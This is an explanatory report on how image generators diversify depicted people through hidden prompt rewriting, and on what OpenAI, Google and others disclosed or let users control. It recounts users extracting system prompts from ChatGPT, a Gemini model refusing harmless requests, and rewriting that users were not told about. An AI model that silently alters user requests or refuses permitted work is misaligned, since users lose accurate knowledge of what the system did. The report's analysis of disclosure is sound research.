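# Disclosing fairness interventions in image generators and letting users control them

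## What is a fairness intervention in an image generator?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that turns a written request (the prompt) into a picture. Examples include OpenAI's DALL·E and ChatGPT Images, Google's Nano Banana and the openly available Stable Diffusion. Developers train these models on huge collections of pictures paired with text, and the output repeats patterns in that data, including who appears as a doctor, a janitor or a bride. A fairness intervention is a deliberate change to the system meant to reduce skewed or stereotyped depictions of groups of people. One such change is diversification, in which the system varies people's race, gender or other traits from one picture to the next when the prompt doesn't specify them. Developers have often done this without showing users, by adding words to the prompt before the image model receives it. They could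 instead tell users about it or let them decide whether they want it.

### Under-specified prompts and defaults

A prompt of ordinary length specifies very little of what a picture will contain. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) lists details that descriptions leave out, including the light, the camera angle, the surface of a carpet and what counts as breakfast where the scene takes place. Gender is often missing too, because English lets a writer mention a boss without indicating whether the boss is a man or a woman. In a realistic picture, though, the boss has a skin colour and an apparent age, even if the prompt mentions neither. A prompt is under-specified when it leaves open a trait that the image must show.

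Hutchinson and colleagues expected models to fill in traits that a prompt leaves open based on what went together in the training pictures, so "a boss addressing workers" might well produce a man. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) supports this, reporting that "doctor" and "CEO" frequently yield lighter-skinned people, while "janitor" yields a wider mix.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured these defaults on 1,831 scenes, each built around a stereotype recorded in earlier research. When the prompt didn't specify the trait, the open model Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. These rates aren't estimates for everyday prompts, because the team selected the scenes from 4,705 candidates, keeping only those where Qwen-Image already tended towards the stereotype. On the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano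 Banana 2 also produced stereotyped pictures, both averaging above 3 on a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5. All four models in the test drew a white couple when asked for a woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom.

Users who want something other than a generator's default can often get it by asking, but not always. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, Dai and colleagues found that requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for its opposite only 54%. When they asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture they sampled showed a man.

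Hutchinson and colleagues described two ways for a developer to handle a trait that the prompt leaves open. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture stays as vague as the text, for instance by showing a stick figure or a person with their back turned. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of pictures that covers the range of things the text could mean, so a request for "a boss" returns many different bosses. Diversification takes the second approach, but the researchers left open which range of possibilities the set should represent. A set of doctors would differ depending on whether it gave every group an equal share, matched the make-up of a national workforce or matched that of the user's own town.

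This kind of variation also exists only across a set of images. Someone who asks for one doctor and gets a woman cannot tell from the picture whether an intervention caused that or whether the generator would have produced a woman anyway.

### From "a doctor at work" to a picture

Suppose a user types "a doctor at work" into a chat assistant that can make images. In the design that OpenAI adopted for DALL·E 3 in 2023, a language model first receives those words together with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. It then writes a longer text, the revised prompt, and sends that to the image model in place of the user's words. This step is called prompt rewriting.

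Prompt rewriting began as a way to get better pictures. Betker, Goh and colleagues trained DALL·E 3 on a mixture in which 95% of the captions were synthetic, long and highly descriptive, as they describe in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. Models tend to do badly on input unlike their training data, and most people type short prompts, so the team had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, expand short captions into long ones. Once a language model is inventing details, a developer needs only one more instruction to specify how it invents demographic ones.

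In the invented example, the system prompt might tell the language model to give every undescribed person a gender and an ancestry. The revised prompt could be "Photo of a South Asian woman in her fifties, a doctor, studying an X-ray in a hospital corridor." This prompt is no longer under-specified, so the image model only has to follow it. On the next run, the language model might describe a young Black man at a patient's bedside.

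The developer could inform the user about the intervention, or offer a choice about it, at several points. Before the user types anything, a help page could describe the practice, or a settings menu could let the user choose. After the request, the assistant could ask whether the user has a particular doctor in mind, or show the revised prompt and wait for approval. The finished picture could come with a note or the revised prompt, perhaps with a button that reruns the original prompt without additions. Asking a question first delays everyone, including the many users who do not care which doctor they get, while a note afterwards reaches the user only once the picture has been made.

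DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT sometimes added ethnicity and gender to users' prompts. In *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*, Jun asked it for "an image of a man", "of a woman" and "of a person" in six languages. ChatGPT turned each request into four revised prompts and made an image from each. Jun collected the revised prompts from the names of the saved image files and found that 66% mentioned an ethnicity, though none of the requests had. Of the revised prompts for "a person", 75% contained a gendered word (40% female, 35% male).

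Jun judged the step "not transparent to users". Yet *Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023) reported that anyone could read the revised prompt by clicking on a picture or, on a phone, by turning the phone sideways. Both observations can be right, because the revised prompt was available but users had to know it existed to look for it.

### Where a developer can build diversification in

A developer can intervene as early as the choice of training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which accompanied the model and describes its risks and tests, gives an example. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, and because women were over-represented in those images, the filter made the model less likely to draw women. OpenAI then loosened this broad filter and relied more on narrow ones, which reduced the bias. This kind of change leaves no text attached to any picture, so the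 developer can only describe it in a document.

Much the same holds for post-training, the further training that follows the main run. When OpenAI built image generation into its GPT-4o model in 2025, it planned to add more diverse examples at this stage (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). Such examples shift the tendencies of the whole model, so any one picture of a doctor has no added phrase to point to and no record of what the doctor would have looked like otherwise. A developer can instead publish statistics. OpenAI ran under-specified prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", and reported that 79% of the people GPT-4o drew were male and 67% white, compared with 86% and 90% for DALL·E 3.

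A system prompt, by contrast, is written text. The one that steered DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT leaked, and Willison published extracts. One rule began "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people to include DESCENT and GENDER". It also required that people in the same occupation not all share a gender or race, and it made exceptions for memes and for the origins of fictional characters. A developer could publish such a prompt voluntarily, which would show readers the rule but not how the language model applied it to a given request.

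The rewriter is the language model that produces the revised prompt. A developer can instruct it to diversify prompts through a system prompt, or can train it to do so, in which case there may be no instruction to publish. Either way, the added words appear in the revised prompt, which is specific to one picture. This makes the rewriter the most convenient place to diversify prompts for anyone who wants to show users what happened to their request.

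A revised prompt is not always available to inspect, even when a language model interprets the user's prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which the language model gives the image generator an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the prompt's meaning, instead of a sentence. Four such systems produced pictures that were more skewed than those from four systems without this kind of language model. Part of the cause was the default system prompt. Without it, the embeddings of neutral job titles had weaker associations with gender. When the team decoded the embeddings back into words, they found gendered terms that no user had typed, and the decoded traits matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. A language step can thus add stereotyped demographic assumptions even when the system has no fairness intervention and produces no revised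 prompt.

Park and colleagues propose FairPro, a method that has the language model write a new system prompt for each request, with instructions to keep every trait the user specified and vary the others. Because these instructions are readable, a product that used FairPro could show them next to the picture.

### DALL·E 3 as a documented case

DALL·E 3 is no longer in service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists May 12, 2026 as the shutdown date for developers, and access in ChatGPT ended on August 30, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. The DALL·E 3 system card is still worth close attention because OpenAI discussed the intervention there and has not continued to do so in later cards. Neither the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) contains anything on demographic representation.

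In 2023 OpenAI gave an early version of the model to a small group of testers and found that most people in the pictures they generated were white, young and female. In response, the company tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts so that it would describe people more diversely, but only when a prompt was "ungrounded", OpenAI's word for one that leaves such traits open. The card shows pictures for "A portrait of a veterinarian" from before and after the tuning.

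Most people in the earlier test's images were female, whereas OpenAI reported in 2025 that 86% were male for the same model. This may be because the earlier sample came from whatever the testers requested, while the later one came from a fixed list of neutral prompts. It is harder to explain why 90% of the individuals DALL·E 3 drew in the later test were white, even after the tuning. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI does not say which instructions ChatGPT was following during that test.

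OpenAI also compared six ways of setting up the rewriting. They differed in whether they used the original or the tuned system prompt, and in whether a second language model then revised the prompt again.

| Second rewriting step | Score with original system prompt | Score with tuned system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No second step | 60.8 | 64.0 (the version deployed) |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

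The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that reflect OpenAI's own view of how the rewriting should behave, and OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64.0 therefore does not mean that 64% of pictures were fair or that 64% of prompts were rewritten correctly. Tuning the system prompt alone raised the score by 3.2 points, while a second rewriting step raised it by more than 10 even without the tuning. OpenAI deployed only the tuned system prompt, citing trade-offs between performance, delay and user experience, so the strength of an intervention that most users did not know about depended partly on how long they would wait for a picture.

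OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt may change its meaning, may carry biases of its own and may not match what the individual user wants. Early versions changed prompts too much. In one example, a scene about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. In another, adding the word "Japanese" changed both an elderly man on a park bench and the blurred scenery behind him. OpenAI also acknowledged that its defaults might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

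OpenAI said it planned to help users customise how ChatGPT works with DALL·E 3, and it referred to custom instructions, a feature that lets users save standing requests. By 2025 it was telling users that they could influence the defaults through personalisation settings and explicit wording. Both are general-purpose tools, and users who do not know that diversification happens have no reason to use them to reduce or increase it.

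Developers who built on DALL·E 3 had even less choice. OpenAI's guide for them, *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, explained that GPT-4 rewrote all prompts and that nobody could turn this off for the time being. It presented the rewriting as a way to get better images and did not mention demographic traits. Microsoft, which sold access to the same model, disclosed more. Its *Prompt transformation* page gave "more diverse and higher-quality images" as the goal, and its service returned the revised prompt with every result, but customers could not turn off the rewriting either.

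### Disclosure, settings and context detection

General disclosure tells the public that an intervention exists, but not which images it affected. For example, the DALL·E 3 system card discloses that ChatGPT adds traits to ungrounded prompts, but a user cannot learn from it whether that happened to a given request. Per-image disclosure tells the user that an intervention was applied to a particular image. Returning the revised prompt comes close, but the user must compare it with the original to find out what the system added, and then guess why.

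A user setting turns diversification on or off, or adjusts it. Nizam and Davis go further by having the user declare the target, which is the mix of people that a set of pictures should show. Their method then writes variants of the prompt in those proportions.

With context detection, software determines from the prompt, without asking the user, whether diversification is appropriate, and does not apply it where the subject already determines who should appear. Google's Gemini got this wrong in 2024, when it generated racially varied German soldiers of the Second World War. OpenAI tests for such errors with prompts like "The founding fathers", and reported that the people in the pictures had the expected traits 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o. If a user explicitly asks for different traits, OpenAI wants the model to comply, even at the expense of historical accuracy. Without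 such a request, the software can't determine from "the founding fathers" alone whether the user is a pupil writing a history essay or someone designing a poster for *Hamilton*.

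## How did users find out about interventions they could not see?

### DALL·E 2 and the words on signs, July 2022

OpenAI began diversifying the people shown in images from its generator DALL·E 2 on July 18, 2022, and announced the change that day in a blog post, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The post described a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it "at the system level" whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company repeated the announcement later that month in *DALL·E now available in beta*, with "CEO" as the example. It did not mention changing users' prompts in either post.

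OpenAI also reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds once the technique was on. It gave no baseline, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

Anyone who compared pictures from before and after July 18 would have seen more variety. As Offert and Phan (2022) observe in *A Sign That Spells*, such a user could only assume that OpenAI had improved how it sampled pictures or had changed what the model had learned, but neither was true. The same day, Andy Baio, a Twitter user, posted the results of trying the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these keywords to the end of some prompts.

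The test works because the prompt stops where the text of the sign should go. If a system adds "black" to "a firefighter", the word describes the firefighter, but if it adds the word after "a person holding a sign that says", the image model paints "black" on the sign.

Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, reported in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). One prompt for a person with a sign produced a Black woman holding the word "BLACK", and a pixel art version produced a woman holding "FEMALE". Zhang also asked for a stick figure in front of a sign and got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". A stick figure doesn't need a race or gender, but the system had apparently added both.

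Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that coherent text rarely appears in a generated picture unless it was in the prompt. This suggested that the stray words on signs were not accidents, although image models often produce strange output. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that when a prompt was "underspecified", the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The target was therefore a mix of people that matches no single country's workforce. How often the system added words remained unknown, because a handful of signs was too few to estimate a rate and OpenAI declined to let New Scientist run its own tests.

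Offert and Phan drew a sharper conclusion, that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". The technical part of this claim is well supported, because the added keywords changed what the image model received but not the model's own tendencies. Those tendencies were strong. Thao Phan later cited research in which DALL·E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". Offert and Phan also argue that the fix was self-serving, and that it concealed racial injustice while OpenAI turned DALL·E 2 into a commercial product. That is an interpretation of the company's motives, which the timing alone can't prove. Their narrower point about disclosure is easier to defend, since readers of OpenAI's announcement had good reason to think the model itself had improved.

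### ChatGPT's instructions for DALL·E 3, late 2023

OpenAI told the public more the following year, through the DALL·E 3 system card and the revised prompts that ChatGPT users could open. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer noticed ChatGPT adding gender and racial diversity to prompts when the model came out, and later recalled this in *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. Within weeks of the release, the practice also had a critical name, "shadow prompting", which Salvaggio's *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* (2023) discusses.

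Software developers who paid to use DALL·E 3 in their own products received the revised prompt with each picture. One of them noticed the added ethnicities by accident and described them in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* The developer had asked for a happy child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The revised prompt described Kate as "a jubilant Caucasian girl who shall remain anonymous" and gave each of her four friends a gender and an ethnicity. The boys were Hispanic and Black, and the girls were South Asian and Middle Eastern. The developer accepted that safety policies might require some rewriting, but thought OpenAI should publish this part of it so that customers could choose whether to accept it or use another model.

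A revised prompt shows how the system changed one request. To learn the rule behind the change, users had to obtain the system prompt, and several did. The version Willison published in October 2023 required ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender explicitly and briefly, in words that described their physical form. It allowed "various" and "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. It also forbade ChatGPT to change the number of people the user had asked for, and identified occupations as a subject where bias had traditionally been a problem.

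The instructions were inconsistent about openness. One line required ChatGPT to summarise the prompts in plain text for the user, but a message it received once the pictures were ready prohibited it from listing them. In Willison's extracts, the word "silently" appears in the rule that had ChatGPT replace the names of real people with generic descriptions, even when the user had asked for no changes. It does not appear in the diversification rule.

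By December the rule had changed. In an essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Conitzer and Leben quote a version that required ChatGPT to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability" and banned the words "various" and "diverse". Its examples of descents were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. A language model that chose evenly from those six would make a third of its people white, because "Caucasian" and "White" mean much the same thing, and none of them East Asian. The list was only a set of examples, so ChatGPT may well have gone beyond it, but the rule required equal shares without clearly defining the groups.

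Conitzer and Leben compare equal shares for each racial group with other targets a developer might choose for pictures of American doctors. Black Americans are about 14% of the US population and 6% of its doctors, and the US Census has five official racial groups.

| Target for the pictures | Black doctors in 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| An equal share for each census group | 20 |
| The make-up of the whole population | 14 |
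| The make-up of the profession | 6 |
| No intervention | Unclear, perhaps fewer than 6 |

They think the second or third target is the best candidate if a developer intervenes at all, though they allow that someone could argue for going further to make up for past unfairness. They warn that equal shares could give a fifth of the generated people a trait that 1% of the population has. In 2022 OpenAI told New Scientist that it weighted its additions by world population. The December 2023 instruction set a different target, so a user who had read only that general disclosure would have been wrong about what ChatGPT was doing.

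These texts came from a chatbot, and chatbots make things up. Willison argues that leaked system prompts are an exception because language models are very good at repeating text they have just received, and he knew of no documented case in which a leaked prompt had proved false. Matching copies are better evidence. Willison obtained the October text independently of the person who first shared it, and a poster in the forum thread quoted the December rule in nearly the same words as Conitzer and Leben. The revised prompts also fit, since Kate's pizza party reads like the product of such a rule.

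In January 2024 Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed the diversification rule from the system prompt. The essay illustrates what Conitzer and Leben call obvious effects with two pictures from that month, made from requests for basketball players and for scientists "hanging out". Two pictures can't show how far the output shifted, and the writers did not know why OpenAI had dropped the rule. The change was easy to miss, and a month later Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) still described OpenAI's system prompts as deliberately including diversity.

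The removal may also explain why 90% of the individuals DALL·E 3 drew from neutral prompts were white, according to figures OpenAI published in 2025. If OpenAI ran that test without the rule, little would have pushed the pictures away from the model's defaults.

### Gemini's historical pictures, February 2024

With Gemini, users noticed the results first. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias*, Google added pictures of people to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, after its own research found that its image generator favoured lighter-skinned faces and men. On February 9 a Reddit user complained that a request for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman had produced someone who was not white. Ten days later a post on X about how hard it was to get white people out of Gemini drew more than 21,000 likes in two days. Both dates come from Know Your Meme's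 timeline, *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection*.

Users then tried historical prompts. A prompt for a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial clothes, according to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). A colleague of the Verge journalist Adi Robertson asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson also tried "a US senator from the 1800s" and reported in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that the results included what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman in the Senate took her seat in 1922, and Robertson argued that such a picture erases the discrimination that kept women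 out.

Nobody outside Google knows how common such pictures were. People share the most absurd ones, and journalists who ran their own tests got mixed results. A Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an engineer, a teacher and a few other subjects, and Gemini drew white people. When Robertson requested "the Founding Fathers" on February 21, nearly everyone in the pictures was a white man. Some of the criticised pictures could be defended as plausible, unlike those of the soldiers and the senators. The Post pointed out that several of the cardinals thought likely to become pope were Black, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

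On February 21, Google admitted to "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but said it was generally good that Gemini's pictures showed a wide range of people. Jack Krawczyk, who directed product management for Gemini, said that Google designed image generation to reflect its global user base and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts, such as one for a person walking a dog. The next day, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

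The fullest explanation came on February 23 from Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) said that Google had "tuned" the feature so that a request for football players would return a range of people. But the tuning did not allow for subjects that plainly should not show a range, and the model became much more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests. Raghavan added that a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. He explained the aim and the failure clearly, but did not mention prompt rewriting, and "tuned" could mean further training of the image model, new instructions to a language model, or both.

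### The reports of hidden rewriting in Gemini

Journalists offered explanations of very uneven quality. Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions, so the newspaper asked Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, what might have happened. Mitchell suggested that Google might be adding ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". She also suggested that Gemini might be making ten pictures, ranking those with darker skin higher and showing only the top four. Both ideas were conjecture. Odd pictures alone don't prove that a system rewrites prompts, since it could produce the same skew by selecting from its output.

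Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into prompts, relying partly on an X user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process. This is weaker evidence than the ChatGPT extracts, because a chatbot can invent a description of its own workings, and Ars Technica had no second copy to compare it with. Platformer presented the rewriting as fact without giving a source. Semafor's *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* attributed the same claim to Bloomberg. Phan was more careful in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, writing that the pictures gave "pretty strong hints" of prompt rewriting but no certainty.

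Gemini's written replies offered better hints. When Robertson asked for a senator, Gemini introduced the pictures as "diverse US senators from the 1800s", although Robertson had not asked for diversity. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) cites replies of this kind as a sign of secret rewriting. The clearest example is a screenshot from X, reproduced by Know Your Meme, in which a user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini refused, then offered a text description with the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", but the user had mentioned none. If the screenshot is genuine, Gemini was replying to words that somebody else had added to the request, and this is the closest parallel in this case to the signs of 2022.

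The most detailed account is Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear* (Pirate Wires, March 2024). According to Solana, when Gemini recognised a request for a picture, it passed the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained this rewriter on examples from a third language model, which worked from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. The rewriter turned "show me an auto mechanic" into several prompts, including one for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and another for an African American woman holding a wrench. The image model checked these prompts against safety rules, generated the pictures, and then checked the pictures too. Solana also reported that colleagues had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch.

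Solana's sources were unnamed employees, and the article, which is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, contains no documents that show this pipeline. But the design is technically ordinary, and it fits both Raghavan's word "tuned" and the odd replies. Gemini probably did rewrite prompts. Only one outlet has reported the three-model design, the warnings before launch and one source's claim that diversity work took up half the engineering hours. If Solana described the design correctly, the rewriter had learned to diversify in training and might have had no instruction for users to extract. It would still have produced revised prompts, which Google could have displayed.

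### How the feature came back

On February 26, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected pictures of people to return to Gemini within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors* reports that he called the original feature "well-intended" but conceded that Google had applied it "too bluntly".

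Gemini's ability to generate images of people returned after about six months. At the end of August 2024, Google introduced a new image model, Imagen 3, and gave paying subscribers early access to the restored feature, starting in English. In its announcement, *New in Gemini*, Google promised to add more users and languages soon. Gemini would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable individuals or any images of children. Google credited technical improvements, better test sets and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad output. It did not explain what had changed in how Gemini chose the people it drew, or whether it still diversified them. Google told users they remained in control because they could ask for changes to any picture they did not like.

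### What the companies disclosed, and when

OpenAI disclosed early, in general terms, that both of its products diversified their pictures. It announced the DALL·E 2 technique on the day it took effect, and it published the DALL·E 3 system card in the month that ChatGPT users got the model. Users therefore already had a way to know about the practice, and what they discovered was how OpenAI did it and in what proportions. Google made its statements of February 21 to 23 only after complaints had spread, and by then the public was learning about the practice from its worst mistakes.

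None of these products labeled pictures to tell users that it had added demographic traits, but some gave users other information about individual pictures. ChatGPT users could read the revised prompt, which included the added words. Gemini users sometimes saw the word "diverse" in the sentence above the pictures, which hinted at an intervention without identifying what Gemini had added. DALL·E 2 users had neither, so they had to write prompts that made the system paint the added words on a sign.

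Showing users the revised prompt would have been most useful in the Gemini case. A picture of a German soldier of 1943 as an Asian woman would still have been wrong, but a user who saw the words "Asian woman" beside it would have known where the mistake came from. Google would also have found it harder to explain the mistake only as "tuning".

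## What can users see and change in current products?

In late 2026, software developers can see more of how prompts are rewritten than the people who type them. Developers connect their own software to an image model through an API, and one of OpenAI's APIs returns the revised prompt along with the picture. For their other current products, OpenAI, Google and xAI either don't return this text or don't make clear whether it exists. None of the three advertises a setting to turn diversification itself on or off. The table also includes two services that closed in 2026, because they disclosed more or offered more control.

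| Product | Does a language model rewrite the prompt? | Who receives the revised prompt? | Is there an off switch? | Does the company say this step varies people's traits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Likely, but not stated | Nobody, judging by the launch post | None announced | No |
| OpenAI Responses API | Yes | The developer | None listed | No, the stated aim is better performance |
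| OpenAI Images API, with GPT Image models | Not stated | Nobody | None listed | No |
| Google's Nano Banana models, through the Gemini API | Not stated, but the models reason before drawing | Nobody, though developers can read the reasoning | Not for the reasoning | No |
| xAI's Grok Imagine API | Formerly yes, now not stated | Unclear | None described | No |
| Google's Imagen (closed 2026) | Yes, by default | The developer, for prompts under 30 words | Yes | No, the stated aim is more detail |
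| Microsoft's DALL·E 3 service (closed March 2026) | Yes | The developer | No | Partly, the stated aim includes "more diverse" images |

### Who receives the revised prompt

One of the two ways developers can use OpenAI's GPT Image models is through the Responses API, where a general language model calls the image model when it needs a picture. OpenAI says the language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and that developers can read the result in a field called revised_prompt. In OpenAI's example, the request is for a grey tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. The original could also have meant that the cat had the scarf, so the revision chose one reading. Revision can also determine whether a doctor is shown as a man or a woman.

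Developers can choose the picture's size, quality, file format and background, but OpenAI lists no option to turn off prompt revision. They could ask the language model to pass on their prompt unchanged, and the returned field would show whether it did.

The Images API takes a prompt without a conversation around it. According to OpenAI's *Images*, a reference guide for developers, this API still has a revised_prompt field, but GPT Image models don't fill it. Either these models use the developer's exact words, or OpenAI revises the prompt without returning the revision. The first explanation is more likely, because OpenAI reserves the field for models "that support prompt revision". Microsoft says explicitly that a missing revised prompt in its own service means the rewriting feature isn't available for that model. If the first explanation is right, a developer can avoid a language model's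 additions by choosing the Images API, though OpenAI doesn't describe the choice this way.

Returning the revised prompt to a developer also doesn't ensure that users see it. A company that builds a greeting-card app on the Responses API, for example, receives the revised prompt and decides whether to show it to its customers.

OpenAI controls what users see in ChatGPT. People make more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and OpenAI's image models in the API. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) presents new ways to direct a picture, including rough sketches, templates and comments placed on part of an image. Users who share a picture can now choose to include the prompt that led to it. OpenAI describes these as prompts "you've used", which suggests they are the user's own words. The post doesn't mention any way to read a revised prompt, which ChatGPT users could do with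 DALL·E 3 by clicking on a picture. The option may still exist, since a launch post doesn't cover every feature.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, used to tell developers plainly that it rewrote prompts. A copy of its earlier documentation, hosted by Apidog, explains that a chat model would revise the prompt and send the result to the image model. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, which the company last updated on November 17, 2026, covers prices, resolutions and editing but not prompt revision.

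xAI's revised prompts may no longer be available, but this is unconfirmed. *Grok Imagine Image*, a guide from fal, which hosts other companies' models, lists an "enhanced prompt" field. The field is empty in the sample response, though that could be a placeholder. xAI's *Release Notes* cover changes as small as new aspect ratios but contain no announcement about revised prompts. xAI may have stopped rewriting prompts, stopped returning the text or merely stopped documenting it. Losing this text would also affect outside researchers, because audits such as *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) need thousands of revised prompts to compare.

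### Google's off switch and what replaced it

Google's Imagen had a documented setting for turning off prompt rewriting, which OpenAI's APIs lack. Google's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, a language model added detail to every prompt unless the developer set the enhancePrompt option to false. Google warned that turning rewriting off might lower image quality and make the images match the prompt less well.

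With the rewriter on, each picture came with its own revised prompt. Google's example is an 18-word request for a Van Gogh-style painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The rewriter turned it into two long descriptions, one with the raccoon in a "finely tailored tuxedo" and the other in "a dapper suit". A request for a doctor might have produced two descriptions of different people, which the developer could have compared.

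However, Google returned this text only if the original prompt was shorter than 30 words. It did not explain whether the rewriter left longer prompts alone or changed them without returning the result. If it changed them, developers who wrote the most detailed prompts couldn't check what Google had added.

The Vertex AI website offered a more open version, in which users could type a prompt, click "Help me write", and read and edit the enhanced text before requesting an image. They could therefore remove an unwanted trait in advance, but they had to choose to do so and make several extra clicks.

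Google now lists all Imagen models as shut down. Its guide *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* told developers that the models would close as early as August 17, 2026, and directed them to the Nano Banana models. The guide's table of Imagen settings and their replacements has no entry for enhancePrompt.

Another change in that guide makes variation harder to notice. Imagen on Vertex AI returned four pictures by default, while a Nano Banana model returns one per request. Four pictures of doctors side by side can show at a glance that the system is varying the doctors' appearance. To make the same comparison with Nano Banana, a developer has to send the request repeatedly.

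Nano Banana models have a reasoning step instead of a documented prompt rewriter. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* explains that the models reason about complex prompts before producing the final image, and may generate up to two interim images to test the composition. Developers can reduce the amount of reasoning in some models, but they can't disable it in the API. They can view the model's thoughts, and they pay for those thoughts even if they don't view them.

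These thoughts could show that the model decided to make a doctor a woman, but they are weaker evidence than a revised prompt. Google's code samples retrieve them from a field named "summary", so they may leave out decisions that affected the picture. A revised prompt containing the words "South Asian woman" would show exactly what reached the image model.

### Why turning off rewriting doesn't turn off diversification

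Imagen's switch turned its entire prompt rewriter on or off. If a developer turned it off and asked for "a doctor at work", the image model would have received only those four words, with no added gender, ancestry, hospital corridor, X-ray or lighting style. Developers had no setting to remove only the demographic details and keep the added scenery, or to vary the doctors' demographics and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

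Turning off the rewriter does not change the image model. A model post-trained to draw a wider range of people will still do so when it receives the user's exact words. If the model has had no such training, turning off the rewriter exposes its defaults, which can be strongly stereotyped.

For the same reason, comparing pictures made with the rewriter on and off can't isolate the effect of diversification. If Imagen had drawn more female doctors with the rewriter on, the cause might have been an instruction to vary people or the rewriter's own tendencies, since a language model that fills in a hospital scene has to describe somebody in it.

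People also have reasons to turn off rewriting that are unrelated to demographics. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,891 participants wrote prompts to reproduce target images. They did better with DALL·E 3 than with DALL·E 2, but automatic prompt revision reduced that advantage by 58%. This is consistent with Google's warning that turning off the rewriter can hurt quality, since someone with a vague idea may welcome added detail, while someone trying to match a particular picture has to work around it. The newsletter notes that a later version of the research found both benefits and harms, depending on the task.

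Ideogram, another image generator, lets ordinary users turn its prompt rewriter, Magic Prompt, on or off. This setting is easier to reach than an API option, but it still controls rewriting as a whole. Users who turned it off to avoid demographic additions would also lose the other details it adds, and turning it on would not necessarily produce a more varied set of people.

### How much variety OpenAI measured in 2025

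Post-training adds no text that a product could display, but statistics can show its effect. OpenAI published some in its March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o. The addendum compares the new model, 4o image generation, with DALL·E 3 on under-specified prompts for individuals and for groups, such as "three construction workers".

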